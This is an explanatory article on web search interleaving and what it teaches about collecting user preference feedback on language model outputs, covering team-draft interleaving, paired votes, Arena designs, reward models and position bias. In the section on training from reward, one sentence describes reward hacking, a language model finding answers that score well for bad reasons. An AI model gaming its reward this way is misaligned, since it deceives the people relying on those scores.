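# Lessons from web search interleaving for online preference feedback on language model outputs

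## Interleaving in web search and feedback in language model products

Interleaving is a way to compare two search ranking methods on real users. A search engine merges the results of both methods into one list, shows it to a user, and credits each click to the method that supplied the clicked result. Search companies have run these tests for about two decades. Companies that build products on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now collect comparable evidence when users pick between two answers, press a thumbs-up or keep a suggested edit. They use this feedback to choose which model to release and to train the next one. Much of what search engineers learned about interpreting clicks applies to this newer feedback, but some of it doesn't, mostly because two chatbot answers can't be merged the way two lists of links can.

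### Why search companies test rankers on live users

A ranker is a method that orders search results for a query. Engineers at a large search engine change their rankers constantly, and most of the changes are small. Measuring these changes accurately still matters. Radlinski and Craswell (2010) point out in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* that a team that wrongly rejects many small, independent improvements misses a large improvement overall.

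The traditional approach is to pay trained judges to grade results. Judges can spot that one of two otherwise identical pages is full of ads, which a searcher in a hurry may never notice. But they often can't tell what the searcher meant. Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* gives the example of the query "florida songs", which might come from someone looking for songs about Florida or from a fan of the rapper Flo Rida. Only the person who typed the query knows which, and the search engine already logs that person's clicks.

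An A/B test can compare two search rankers by giving each to half the users and comparing the average number of clicks. Raw click counts are a poor measure of which ranker is better, partly because it is unclear whether more clicks are good or bad. A person who clicks five results may have found five useful pages, or may have failed four times before finding one.

More sophisticated averages have the same problem. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims describes an early search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school that ran three rankers. People who judged the results found the rankers substantially different in quality, yet over roughly 1,400 queries the average positions of clicked links were 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, each with an error margin of about one position. Joachims attributes this to people scanning only the first ten or so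 links and clicking the most promising ones. A click is therefore evidence that a link looked better than nearby links from the same ranker. Radlinski and Craswell report a similar failure on a collection of academic articles, where none of the time to the first click, the rank of that click, or the share of abandoned queries reliably tracked ranking quality, even when the differences in quality were large.

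Some users click on everything, others read the summaries and leave, and one group in an A/B test may happen to search for harder things that week. All of this variation adds noise to the comparison. Interleaving removes most of it, because the same person with the same query at the same moment chooses among the results of both rankers. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2017), in *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees*, describe this as the difference between a between-subject and a within-subject experiment, and say that interleaving can require up to 100 times less data.

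### Team-draft interleaving, step by step

The best-known way to merge the lists is team-draft interleaving. The two rankers take turns adding their highest-ranked result that is not already in the merged list, much as two captains take turns picking players for a friendly match.

Take two short lists, with letters standing for web pages:

- Ranker A returns P, Q, R, S.
- Ranker B returns P, T, Q, U.

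A coin toss decides who picks first. Suppose it comes up for B. B adds its best result, P. Now it is A's turn, and A's own favourite is also P, which is already on the page, so A adds the best of what remains, Q. Each side has one result, so there is another toss. This time it favours A, which adds R. B then adds T. If the page has room for four results, the user sees this:

| Position | Result | Team | Clicked? |
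|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | B | yes |
| 2 | Q | A | yes |
| 3 | R | A | yes |
| 4 | T | B | no |

The user clicks P, Q and R. A's team has two clicked results and B's team has one, so this query counts as a win for A. Radlinski and Craswell counted only the number of distinct results clicked, ignoring repeat clicks, click order and link position. They also changed the method so that a ranker skips any result nearly identical to one already on the page, because the same article often appears at several web addresses.

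B got credit for P only because of the coin toss. Both rankers put P first, so a click on P doesn't show which ranker is better. For another user, the toss goes the other way and A gets P, so the credit evens out over many queries.

Team-draft interleaving has a known flaw, which Oosterhuis and de Rijke describe as a lack of fidelity. Fidelity requires a ranker to win on average if it places every relevant result at least as high as the other ranker does, and at least one of them higher. Suppose A returns X, Y, Z and B returns Y, Z, X, and only Z is relevant. Whoever picks first, A takes X and B takes Y. Z then goes to the winner of the second coin toss. If users click only Z, A and B each get credit half the time, so the experiment shows a draw on average even though B is better because it ranks Z higher.

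Craswell and Radlinski describe a different credit rule that would catch this. It compares each clicked result's rank in the two original lists and gives the ranker that placed it higher points equal to the difference. Under that rule, a click on Z always gives B one point. However, the experimenters must then calculate how often to show each possible merged list so that neither ranker benefits from the top positions. Team-draft is still used because it is simple, and because this flaw matters less over a large and varied stream of queries than in a three-result example.

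### Turning wins, losses and ties into one number

Each query on which the merged list appears ends in a win for A, a loss for A, or a tie. The usual summary gives A all of its wins and half of the ties, divides by the number of comparisons, and subtracts one half:

Δ = (wins + ties / 2) / (wins + losses + ties) − 1/2

Suppose that over 1,000 queries A wins 400, loses 300 and ties 300. Then A's share is (400 + 150) / 1,000, or 55%, and Δ is 5 percentage points. Δ ranges from minus 50 to plus 50, and zero means no preference. It measures how often users favoured A, not how much better A's results were when they did.

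Splitting the ties is one convention, but Radlinski and Craswell drop them. On the same data, A would then win 400 out of 700, or 57%, which is 7 points above half. A would still win, but by a different margin, so two experiments are comparable only if they treat ties the same way.

How queries without clicks are counted can change the size of a measured lead, as a small test by Joachims shows. He built a search engine called Striver, trained its ranker on clicks, and compared it with Google's ranking at the time, using about 20 researchers and students in Dortmund. The test merged the two rankings with an older method, which ensures that a user reading down from the top has always seen nearly equal numbers of links from each. People clicked more of the trained ranker's top links on 29 queries, more of Google's on 13, and equally many on 27. They clicked nothing on the other 19. If ties count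 as half a win for each side, the trained ranker scores about 12 points above 50 percent on the 69 queries with a click, but only 9 points above if the 19 queries without clicks are included as ties. It wins either way, and Joachims found the result statistically significant. Chatbot companies face the same choice about how to count missing feedback on a far larger scale, since most of their users give no feedback most of the time.

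### Four requirements for a fair comparison

In 2003 Joachims set out four requirements that a test of this kind should meet:

1. The user does not know which ranker supplied which result.
2. Biases unrelated to quality cancel out.
3. The search experience changes little.
4. Clicks reflect preference.

Hiding which ranker proposed each link is mostly a matter of formatting. Striver gave every link the same layout, so users could not tell which ranker it came from. People are more likely to click links at the top of a list than at the bottom (position bias). A coin toss cancels this bias by giving each ranker the top position equally often.

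Oosterhuis and de Rijke state the requirement for the search experience precisely and call it considerateness. The merged list must never show a result higher than every ranker would have placed it. So if the rankers agree on the first three results, the user sees those three in their usual places. Team-draft meets this requirement because each result it adds is some ranker's best remaining choice. Interleaving may even serve users better than an A/B test. If the new ranker fails badly on a query, half the page still comes from the old one, whereas some users in an A/B test would see only the new ranker's results.

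Interleaving assumes that clicks reflect preference, and no merging rule can guarantee this. Joachims assumes only that users click a more relevant link somewhat more often than a less relevant one, provided nothing else about the presentation differs. An attractive summary can break this assumption. The best way to check it is to compare clicks with another measure of quality. Radlinski and Craswell compared interleaving with judges' grades on about 12,000 queries for five pairs of rankers from a commercial search engine, and the two methods mostly agreed on which ranker was better. I think this is decent evidence for web search, where a useless page wastes a few seconds and the user soon finds out. It doesn't automatically apply to confident language model text that the reader can't check.

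### What language model products collect

Chatbot companies gather both explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user deliberately gives about an answer, such as a vote, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a reaction. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a product logs for some other reason and that someone later interprets as a judgment. A click on a search result is implicit feedback because the searcher clicked to see the page, not to rate it.

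The feedback method most similar to interleaving is the side-by-side choice, in which a user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Google's *Feedback* page describes this in AI Studio, the company's workbench for developers, where two responses occasionally appear next to each other. Google records the conversation, both responses, the vote, the settings, and which model wrote each response. As with interleaving, the same person compares both options for the same request, but here the user can tell that a comparison is taking place. A complaint on OpenAI's community forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes ChatGPT's version, which tells users that they are giving feedback on a new version and asks "Which response do you prefer?" The poster deletes the chat whenever this appears. Radlinski and Craswell had noted this problem in search, where comparing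 whole result pages side by side requires a different interface, which takes users out of their natural setting.

Users rate one answer at a time with thumbs and written comments. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) lists the feedback features ChatGPT offered in May 2023: a thumb up or down, a text box that opened after either one, tick-boxes for problems such as false or harmful answers, and, after a user requested a new answer, a question about whether it was better, worse or the same. That last question is also a comparison, but a biased one, because people tend to request another answer when the first disappointed them. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and argue that features like these encourage quick, individual remarks about performance and don't let users discuss anything with each other.

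Emoji reactions are an even lighter form of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Love" heart, which users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Joachims wrote in 2002 that searchers are rarely willing to give explicit feedback, and chatbot users seem no more willing. The heart is explicit feedback by the definition above, because a user who attaches one is deliberately saying something about the message, although Han and colleagues call it an implicit signal.

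Behavioural data is far more plentiful. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept some suggestions and ignore others, and each decision leaves a record. Behaviour in conversation is harder to interpret. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) logged whether users of Meta's social chat characters carried on within ten minutes of a reply, and took this as a sign of engaging and satisfactory content. People also carry on when they have to repeat a question, so this measure has the five-clicks problem too.

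Another approach uses a language model to interpret what the user wrote next. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a model reads the user's reaction and scores the assistant's attempt 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for needing adjustment or 0 for wrong, and leaves the score blank if the case is unclear. In a later version, the model first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict, and scores the attempt only if it is.

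### From choices to a trained model

A search team comparing two rankers only needs to know which one won. Chatbot companies usually want to use comparison feedback for training too, which requires a model of preference, a way to predict preferences for answers nobody has rated, and a procedure for updating the language model accordingly.

The standard model of preference is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every option a strength score s and makes the chance that one beats another depend only on the difference:

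P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The 55% share in the interleaving example would correspond to a lead of 0.2. Because only differences count, adding ten points to every score does not change the percentages. The model also uses a single scale of quality. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A must lead C by two. No set of scores can therefore fit people's preferences if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

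A reward model is trained to predict a human judgment, and its score is then used to train a language model. It is typically a language model itself, modified to read a conversation and an answer and output a number. Nie and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on pairs in which one answer was chosen and the other rejected. The training loss for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected), where P is computed from the reward model's two scores instead of the strengths. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 18% and the loss 1.70, and training would raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Nie and colleagues also trained a second model that reads both answers at once and predicts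 which is better, and used it as a cross-check when evaluating new chat models. The pairwise formula doesn't apply to a thumb or a heart, because there is no rejected answer to compare against. Han and colleagues instead trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a message receives a heart. They used a million training examples and raised the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%, so that the classifier had enough of them to learn from.

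Training on reward then works as a loop. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Han and colleagues sampled four answers at a time and trained on the best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The penalty is needed because the reward model only predicts human judgment, and a language model trained hard enough on its scores will find answers that score well for bad reasons (reward hacking). OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in such a loop, with paid trainers instead of users. It took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, selected a message the model had written, sampled alternatives to it, and had the trainers rank them. It then trained the reward model on the rankings and repeated the loop several times. By GPT-4, OpenAI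 was also using feedback from the public. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that it used answers ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, together with extra labelled comparisons, to train reward models for reducing invented facts.

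## Choosing what the user compares

Interleaving works because a searcher can open one link on a results page and ignore the next, and because the page's value is roughly the sum of its links' values. If either condition fails, crediting each click to the ranker that supplied the link no longer shows which ranker is better. Language model answers don't divide into parts that meet these conditions.

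Chapelle and colleagues (2012) warned in *Large-Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* that interleaving can't measure qualities of the whole page, such as diversity. Suppose people search for "jaguar", and ranker A returns four pages about the car company while ranker B alternates between A's top two car pages and two pages about the animal. If three in four searchers want the cars and open every car page they see, A wins all of their queries, because more of the car pages in the interleaved list are always credited to A. A therefore wins the experiment, even though its own page would have given one in four searchers nothing they wanted.

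A reader can't click on the second paragraph of a chatbot's answer and skip the third. Alternating paragraphs from two models would repeat and contradict each other, and code from one would call functions that only the other had defined. The value of an answer also isn't the sum of the values of its parts, since one false step can make an otherwise correct proof worthless. Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, describe a written synthesis replacing the ranked list, with ranking likely to remain as a component of the system.

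Some language model outputs do still come apart. If two models each suggest ten corrections to an essay, a product can merge the suggestions, let the writer accept or dismiss each one, and credit the model that proposed it. For most other outputs, a team has to show two whole answers, give the user one model at a time, or move the interleaving down to the search step beneath the answer. None of these options fully meets Joachims's four requirements:

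| Design | Hides the source | Unrelated biases cancel | Experience changes little | Choices reflect the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chat answers side by side | Yes, if names are hidden | Partly: order can be random, but earlier turns may favour one model | No: there are two answers to read | Only what a quick reading reveals |
| Two stacked code completions | Yes | Mostly, with random order | Mostly | Yes, at the moment of insertion |
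| Random model per conversation | Yes | On average, with more noise | Yes | Only indirectly, through behaviour |
| Random model per turn | Partly: the style may shift | No: earlier turns carry over | Partly | Unclear which turn a reaction concerns |
| Interleaved retrieval under one answer | Yes | Mostly, with random draft order | Yes | No: the model makes the choice |

### Two chat answers side by side

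Radlinski and Craswell objected that showing searchers two rankings side by side changes their experience. Chapelle and colleagues made the same objection and added that the design may not yield meaningful clicks. Most language model products use it anyway. Asking users for an explicit vote partly solves the problem with clicks, since nobody has to guess what a click meant, but seeing two responses side by side still changes the user's experience.

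The best-known version runs on the public website of Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and learns the names after voting. New models then write the next pair of answers. Visitors to such a site expect to compare models, unlike someone who opens a chatbot just to fix a contract clause.

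Reading takes most of the user's effort. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, examined three kinds of coding help in which users had picked between two outputs. The median chat answer was about 50 times as long as the median code completion and about ten times as long as the median edit to existing code. The median pair of completions differed by five lines, while the code in the median pair of chat answers differed by 123 lines. A user who votes on such a pair of chat answers after a few seconds can't have checked most of the differences.

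Other people also agree with the user's choice more often for some kinds of output than for others. Mittal and colleagues compared users' picks with the majority view of annotators on 30 examples of each kind of output. The majority agreed with the user on 25 completions, 21 chat answers and 20 edits. These samples are small, and length doesn't fully explain the differences, because edits are short and had the lowest agreement.

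A product can limit how much users have to read by asking for comparisons only occasionally. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) built comparisons into two working apps with more than 46,611 active users. At random points in a conversation, the system sends the conversation so far to several models and asks the user to pick the best reply. By July 2025 this had produced 501,003 usable pairwise comparisons. The default format is multiple choice, which the system converts into pairs. A pick from three replies gives two pairs, the winner against each of the others, but no comparison between the two losers. The system can also compare two settings of a single model, which is often what a product team wants to know.

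Arena (2026) has tried something similar, occasionally showing a paired choice in an ordinary chat with one model and then returning the user to that chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the experiment has converted 10% of these single-model sessions since March 2026. The prompts were longer and harder than those in the standard format, more often involved coding, and came with earlier conversation.

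That earlier conversation caused a bias that interleaving doesn't have. Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the previous turns. Perhaps its style fits better with what the user has already read, or users who chose one company's model like how that company's models write. Randomising which response appears on the left can't remove this bias. Arena added a term to its Bradley-Terry model to estimate the size of the advantage and separate it from the strength scores. A company testing a new version against its current one should check for the same problem, because the current version will have written all the earlier turns.

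### Faults that appear only in use

A vote on a single turn records which answer looked better before anyone relied on it. This hardly matters for a question about the capital of Peru, but many of the important faults in a program, a plan or a long piece of research appear after the vote.

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, studied websites and games that language models had built for Arena's users. They give the example of a game that compiles but freezes when the scene changes, or whose characters' animations don't match their movement. Their 6,858 paired choices include only those where the user spent between one and ten minutes trying the two sites before voting. They tested how well automated judges could predict the votes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a record of an agent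 using the sites as well. A second judge showed no significant difference, so the gain from watching the sites in use is modest and depends on the judge.

Their second dataset illustrates the problem with single-turn votes more directly. It follows 67 game projects over 828 user turns and uses complaints in those turns to identify broken requirements. This produced 323 broken requirements, each checked by a person. For example, if a user complains that the player falls through the platforms, the requirement that players can stand on platforms is marked as broken in that version. Someone voting on the first screenshot could easily have chosen a game with this fault.

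Users would catch more of these problems if they could try both outputs for several minutes, but few will do so for every request. Teams that want to keep paired choices therefore have a reason to use them for short outputs that users can check quickly.

### Copilot Arena: stacked completions in an editor

Code completion fits that description well. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, an extension for the code editor VS Code that suggests how to continue or fill in the code a programmer is writing. It shows two suggestions, one above the other, whereas ordinary completion tools show one in grey text. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to ignore both. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it, so the programmer doesn't have to answer a separate question.

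The extension keeps the comparison fair in several ways. It waits until both suggestions are ready before showing either, so that a model doesn't win by being faster. It puts them in random order because users strongly favoured the top one. When the two are identical it shows a single copy, and it reveals the model names only after the vote. Over three months it collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, a tiny share of the 4.5 million suggestions it served. The median vote came 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared, which Chi, Chen and colleagues take as a sign that users considered both.

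Withholding the faster suggestion means the user always waits for the slower model. Programmers expect completions almost immediately, and they were less likely to accept either suggestion the longer they waited. The researchers therefore changed how often each pair of models appeared. Suppose three models always take 0.5, 0.8 and 3 seconds. The user waits 0.8 seconds for the pair of fast models and 3 seconds for either of the other pairs. If all three pairs are equally common, the average wait is about 2.3 seconds. Showing the fast pair 60% of the time and the others 20% each reduces it to about 1.7 seconds.

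The real version uses past data to estimate the distribution of waiting times for each pair, then searches for the sampling probabilities that minimise the expected wait. On its own, this would show the fastest pair every time and collect no votes on the other models. A temperature setting therefore moves the probabilities closer to equal, and the researchers set it so that every model still received at least 2,000 votes. The median wait fell from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. This doesn't remove the effect of speed entirely. If impatient users drop out when a slow model is involved, that model's votes come disproportionately from patient users.

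Chi, Chen and colleagues used the votes to rank ten models and compared the result with existing rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, 0.48 with its general ranking, and at most 0.1 with most static benchmarks, which score models on a fixed set of problems. With only ten models, these figures are imprecise, and even 0.62 falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The results don't show that human votes generally agree or that benchmarks are useless.

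The difference in tasks is a more convincing reason to test inside the product, because a model that wins on algorithm problems can lose on the work users bring. Algorithm problems, which benchmarks often use, made up only 18% of Copilot Arena's data. Most of its requests were to fill a gap between existing pieces of code, compared with only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts. Switching from algorithm problems to website and server code changed how often one model beat another by more than about 17 percentage points in 28 of 90 possible cases. Switching from Python to other programming languages produced a change that large in only 6.

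Users are also comparing the software around each model. At first, chat models were almost unusable for filling gaps in code, mostly because they repeated surrounding code or got the formatting wrong, and programmers would have been voting on those errors. The researchers fixed this by having the models repeat some of the surrounding code and then removing the overlap automatically. This raised Llama 3.1 70B from 7% to 49% correct on a standard test.

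Of the paired designs, Copilot Arena is the closest to search interleaving. The programmer is doing real work, chooses with one keystroke, and knows things about the project that an outside judge doesn't. But the choice doesn't show whether the accepted code ran correctly or whether the programmer soon deleted it. Chi, Chen and colleagues suggest measuring in future work how long accepted code survives. They also acknowledge that showing two suggestions after a longer wait doesn't perfectly match an ordinary completion tool.

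### Whether speed should count

Cognition, which makes the code editor Windsurf, made the opposite decision about waiting. Its *Wave 14* (2026) announced a mode in which two agents with hidden names work on the same task side by side. Users pay the price of one run for both. They can send follow-up messages to both agents at once or continue each conversation separately. Separate conversations are more natural, but they lose the main advantage of a paired test because the agents no longer answer the same requests.

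The editor doesn't hold back the faster agent, so users can vote for it as soon as it finishes if the result is good enough. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reported 40,000 votes in the first week, from conversations averaging three to six turns. Some small, fast models beat larger ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 over GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash over Gemini 3 Pro. The company's product manager concluded that "the people want speed". Cognition's own fast model also did well, which the company admits looks awkward.

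The final ratings in Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), as of June 30, are less dramatic than the early results. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished four points ahead of GPT-5.2, which corresponds to winning 50.6% of the time and is well within the margins of error. The large Claude Opus 4.6 came first, and Grok Code Fast, one of the early surprise winners, came last of the 13 models listed. Speed helped some models, but it didn't determine the ranking.

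Whether to hold back the faster answer depends on what the votes are for. A team choosing which model to release should usually let speed count, since users will experience it. A team collecting votes to train a reward model should hold the faster answer back. The reward model's only input is the text, so if users chose an answer because it arrived first, training will wrongly attribute their choice to the quality of the text.

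### One model per conversation, or per turn

Showing users two complete attempts becomes impractical when a task takes an hour. Arena reports that in one week on its service for agents, coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code each. In a paired test, the user would have to review two programs of that length.

Arena (2026) instead assigns each session to one randomly chosen model and keeps it for the whole conversation, sometimes for hundreds of turns. The user never learns which model it is. This is an A/B test with many versions at once. For each measure of success, such as users confirming that a task is done, the calculation is essentially:

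effect of a model = average outcome in its sessions − average outcome if every model were equally common

If users confirm success on 60% of one model's tasks and the average across models is 52%, that model's effect is +8 points. Adding a strong new model raises the average and so lowers every other model's effect, even if those models haven't changed.

This design gives users nothing extra to read and no second model to wait for, and it can capture faults that appear late in a task. But like any A/B test, it is less sensitive than a paired comparison. Arena can partly make up for this with volume. By August 13, 2026, its leaderboard drew on 1,793,983 sessions and 49 models, or about 37,000 sessions per model. Most product teams have fewer users or want to detect smaller differences.

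Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Arena's original measure of how well a model responded to corrections covered only turns where the user had corrected it, so a model that got things right the first time received no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge. Paired votes avoid this problem because the user decides what matters.

Arena also sometimes switches models mid-session when a response is likely to fail and break the session. This helps the user, but a team copying the design needs to decide in advance how to count these sessions. Dropping them would remove some of a model's worst failures from its record.

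Choosing a new model at random for every turn is a possible compromise because the same person uses several models on the same task, but the turns aren't independent. If model A gives a wrong figure in the first turn and model B builds a table from it in the second, the user's complaint counts against B even though A made the mistake. The advantage Arena found for models from the same organisation suggests that even a good answer may be rated lower when it follows one from another organisation's model. Per-turn assignment makes most sense when requests are nearly independent, as with separate factual questions in one chat.

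### Interleaving the search step

Many chatbots still produce a list of results when they search for sources. In retrieval-augmented generation, a component called the retriever searches a collection of documents, and a language model uses the best passages to write an answer that cites its sources. A team with two retrievers can interleave their results exactly as a search engine does.

Irwin, Turnbull and Grainger (2025) teach this method to search engineers in *Interleaving for better RAG evaluation*. They start from the problem that a generated summary above the search results reduces clicks, the engineers' usual evidence. They use team-draft interleaving to merge passages from two or more retrievers, then have a language model write an answer from the merged list. Each citation in the answer counts like a click for the retriever that supplied the passage.

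The user reads one ordinary answer and needn't know that a test is running. The extra wait is small if the two searches run at the same time. Random draft order still matters, because a model might favour passages near the top of its input, just as searchers favour results near the top of the page.

This measures the language model's preference, as Irwin and colleagues themselves describe it; the user hasn't chosen anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can retrieve irrelevant documents and still guess the right answer, or retrieve perfect evidence and fail to use it. A useless passage may therefore get credit by being cited, while a good one may get none. An outdated passage that misleads the model also counts as a win for its retriever.

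The decomposition assumption is a problem here too. If retriever A finds the general rule and retriever B finds the exception, the merged list may support a better answer than either could alone. Citation counts would only divide the credit between them, and asking the user to rate the answer doesn't help, because the answer came from both.

Citation credit is therefore useful for screening many retriever changes with little effort, provided the team then compares complete answers from the most promising ones. *RankArena* (2025) supports that second step with blind, randomised comparisons in which people judge either the retrieved results or whole systems, including the generated answer. People in Search Arena likewise vote on complete search-assisted answers. People must again read two answers, but they, rather than the language model, now decide which retriever served the question better.

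## Measuring position bias and correcting for it

Showing two answers in random order stops position from favouring either model on average, but some users will still choose by position. Their votes add noise, so a team needs more votes to reach the same conclusion. Search researchers measured this bias about twenty years ago and found ways to work around it, but only some of the products that now ask users to pick between two outputs measure it.

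### What searchers look at and what they click

People click the first search result far more often than the second, either because it is usually better or because it comes first. To find out which, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes while they searched and secretly changed the order of Google's results for some of them.

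The students had ten questions to answer, using any queries they liked. Some questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and others for a fact, such as where to find New York's tallest mountain. In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's ordinary results, and the researchers got usable eye recordings from 29. These 29 looked at the top two summaries almost equally often but clicked the first much more.

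The second phase used 22 new students, and 16 of them had usable recordings. Six of the 16 saw the normal results, five saw the top two swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse order. When the researchers asked afterwards, no student had suspected anything.

Reversing the order of the results moved the average clicked rank from 2.66 to 4.03. The average would have stayed at 2.66 if students had clicked purely by position, and moved to about 8.3 on a page of ten results if they had ignored position and followed the good links down. The actual shift was about a quarter of that difference. Scrolling probably partly explains why it wasn't larger, since only the first five or six links fit on the screen.

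Swapping the top two results is a cleaner test, because students usually looked at both. Separate judges rated how promising each summary was. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, give the clicks according to which link the judges preferred. These are the cases where a student clicked exactly one of the top two:

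| Judges' view | Normal order: clicked first / second | Swapped order: clicked first / second |
|---|---|---|
| First link better | 19 / 1 | 15 / 1 |
| Second link better | 5 / 2 | 10 / 7 |
| Equally good | 9 / 1 | 11 / 3 |

With the normal order, students chose the better link 19 times out of 20 when it came first, but only 2 times out of 7 when it came second. With the swapped order the figures were 15 out of 16 and 7 out of 17. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.003). Joachims and colleagues suspect that students trusted Google to put the best result first. The counts are small and come from a few students, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of its exact size.

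Joachims and colleagues also looked for a way to correct for position bias in clicks a search engine had already logged. Someone who clicks the third result but not the second has probably seen the second and passed over it. In the first phase, when students clicked the third result, they had already looked at the second summary 83% of the time. The researchers therefore counted a click as a preference for that result over every unclicked result above it. These preferences matched the judges' 80.8% of the time, not far below the 89.5% agreement between judges.

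The rule causes trouble in training, though. Radlinski and Joachims point out in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* that every preference collected this way contradicts the order on the page, so a ranker could satisfy all of them by reversing that order.

### Swapping neighbouring results

Radlinski and Joachims proposed a method called FairPairs, which changes the page slightly before the user sees it:

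1. Toss a coin to decide whether to pair the results as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, or as 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on.
2. Toss another coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its two results.
3. When the user clicks the lower result in a pair, count a vote for it over the upper one.

Swapping two adjacent results moves each by only one place, so the page stays nearly as good as before. Suppose P and Q form a pair on 2,000 pages, with each on top half the time. Users click P on 80 of the 1,000 pages where it is lower, and Q on 50 of the 1,000 pages where it is lower. Position bias affected both counts equally, so P's lead reflects what users thought of the two results.

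FairPairs ignores clicks on the upper result because users who click it may never have looked at the lower one. In the eye-tracking data, students who clicked the second result had already looked at the first summary 76% of the time, but students who clicked the first result had already looked at the second summary only 57% of the time.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that users respond to a result's relevance rather than to the particular page, so the method has trouble with pages that users already know and skip. The second is that a result's own relevance affects its clicks more than the relevance of the result above it does. Radlinski and Joachims tested the second assumption on a search engine for about 350,000 academic articles, collecting 48,976 clicks over three months. They had no one to judge relevance, so they assumed the fiftieth result was usually worse than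 the top eight and sometimes swapped it with one of them.

As expected, users clicked the lower result in a pair less often when it was the result originally ranked fiftieth. The quality of the upper result had a much smaller effect, in a direction that may be surprising. Users were slightly less likely to click the lower result when the upper one was bad, perhaps because they gave up on the page. Position bias was strong. When the fiftieth result appeared first or second, users clicked it on more than 5% of queries, more often than they clicked the fifth result in its usual place.

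Interleaving's coin toss balances position in advance in the same way, so nobody has to estimate how much users favour the top spot. But position bias still adds noise, because a searcher who clicks only the top link credits whichever ranker won the toss. A search engine with millions of queries can usually tolerate this noise, but a product with a few thousand votes may have to record the order and estimate its effect afterwards.

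### Copilot Arena's first completion

Copilot Arena is a code editor extension that shows two suggestions, one above the other. Chi and colleagues found that users chose the first one 86% of the time. The order was random, so the first suggestions were no better on average than the second.

The researchers wondered whether users pressed Tab by reflex because it is easier than Shift+Tab. The median user took 6 seconds to accept the first suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the second, so the researchers concluded that the choice wasn't automatic. That seems right, but 6 seconds is also long enough to read one short suggestion, find it good enough and never look at the other.

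The main ranking doesn't correct for this. Chi and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model by logistic regression, in which the outcome is whether the top suggestion won:

log-odds(top wins) = s(top) − s(bottom)

This formula gives the top suggestion a 50% chance whenever the two models are equally strong. To fit position, one adds an intercept, b:

log-odds(top wins) = s(top) − s(bottom) + b

If users choose the top suggestion 86% of the time when both suggestions are equally good, b is about 1.8. The published regression has no intercept. In a further analysis, the researchers added response time and length to the model, but not position.

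Leaving out the position bias term b doesn't favour any model, because every model had the same chance of appearing on top, so with enough votes the ranking should still be correct. But votes decided by position pull every win rate towards 50%, so the scores understate how much users preferred the better suggestions.

### Other evidence from people

Not everyone who compares two outputs has this bias. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of responses and found no tendency to favor the first or the second (p = 0.593). Perhaps annotators read both because that is their task, while a programmer who likes the first suggestion has no reason to read the second.

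*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports multilingual data in which annotators who picked a winner chose response A between 58% and 64% of the time on four of five criteria. This would be evidence of position bias only if the responses had been randomly assigned to A and B. If A came more often from the stronger model, careful annotators would also choose it more often. Even when people choose the left and right answers equally often, they may not read both equally. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) found that people read the left answer faster than the right.

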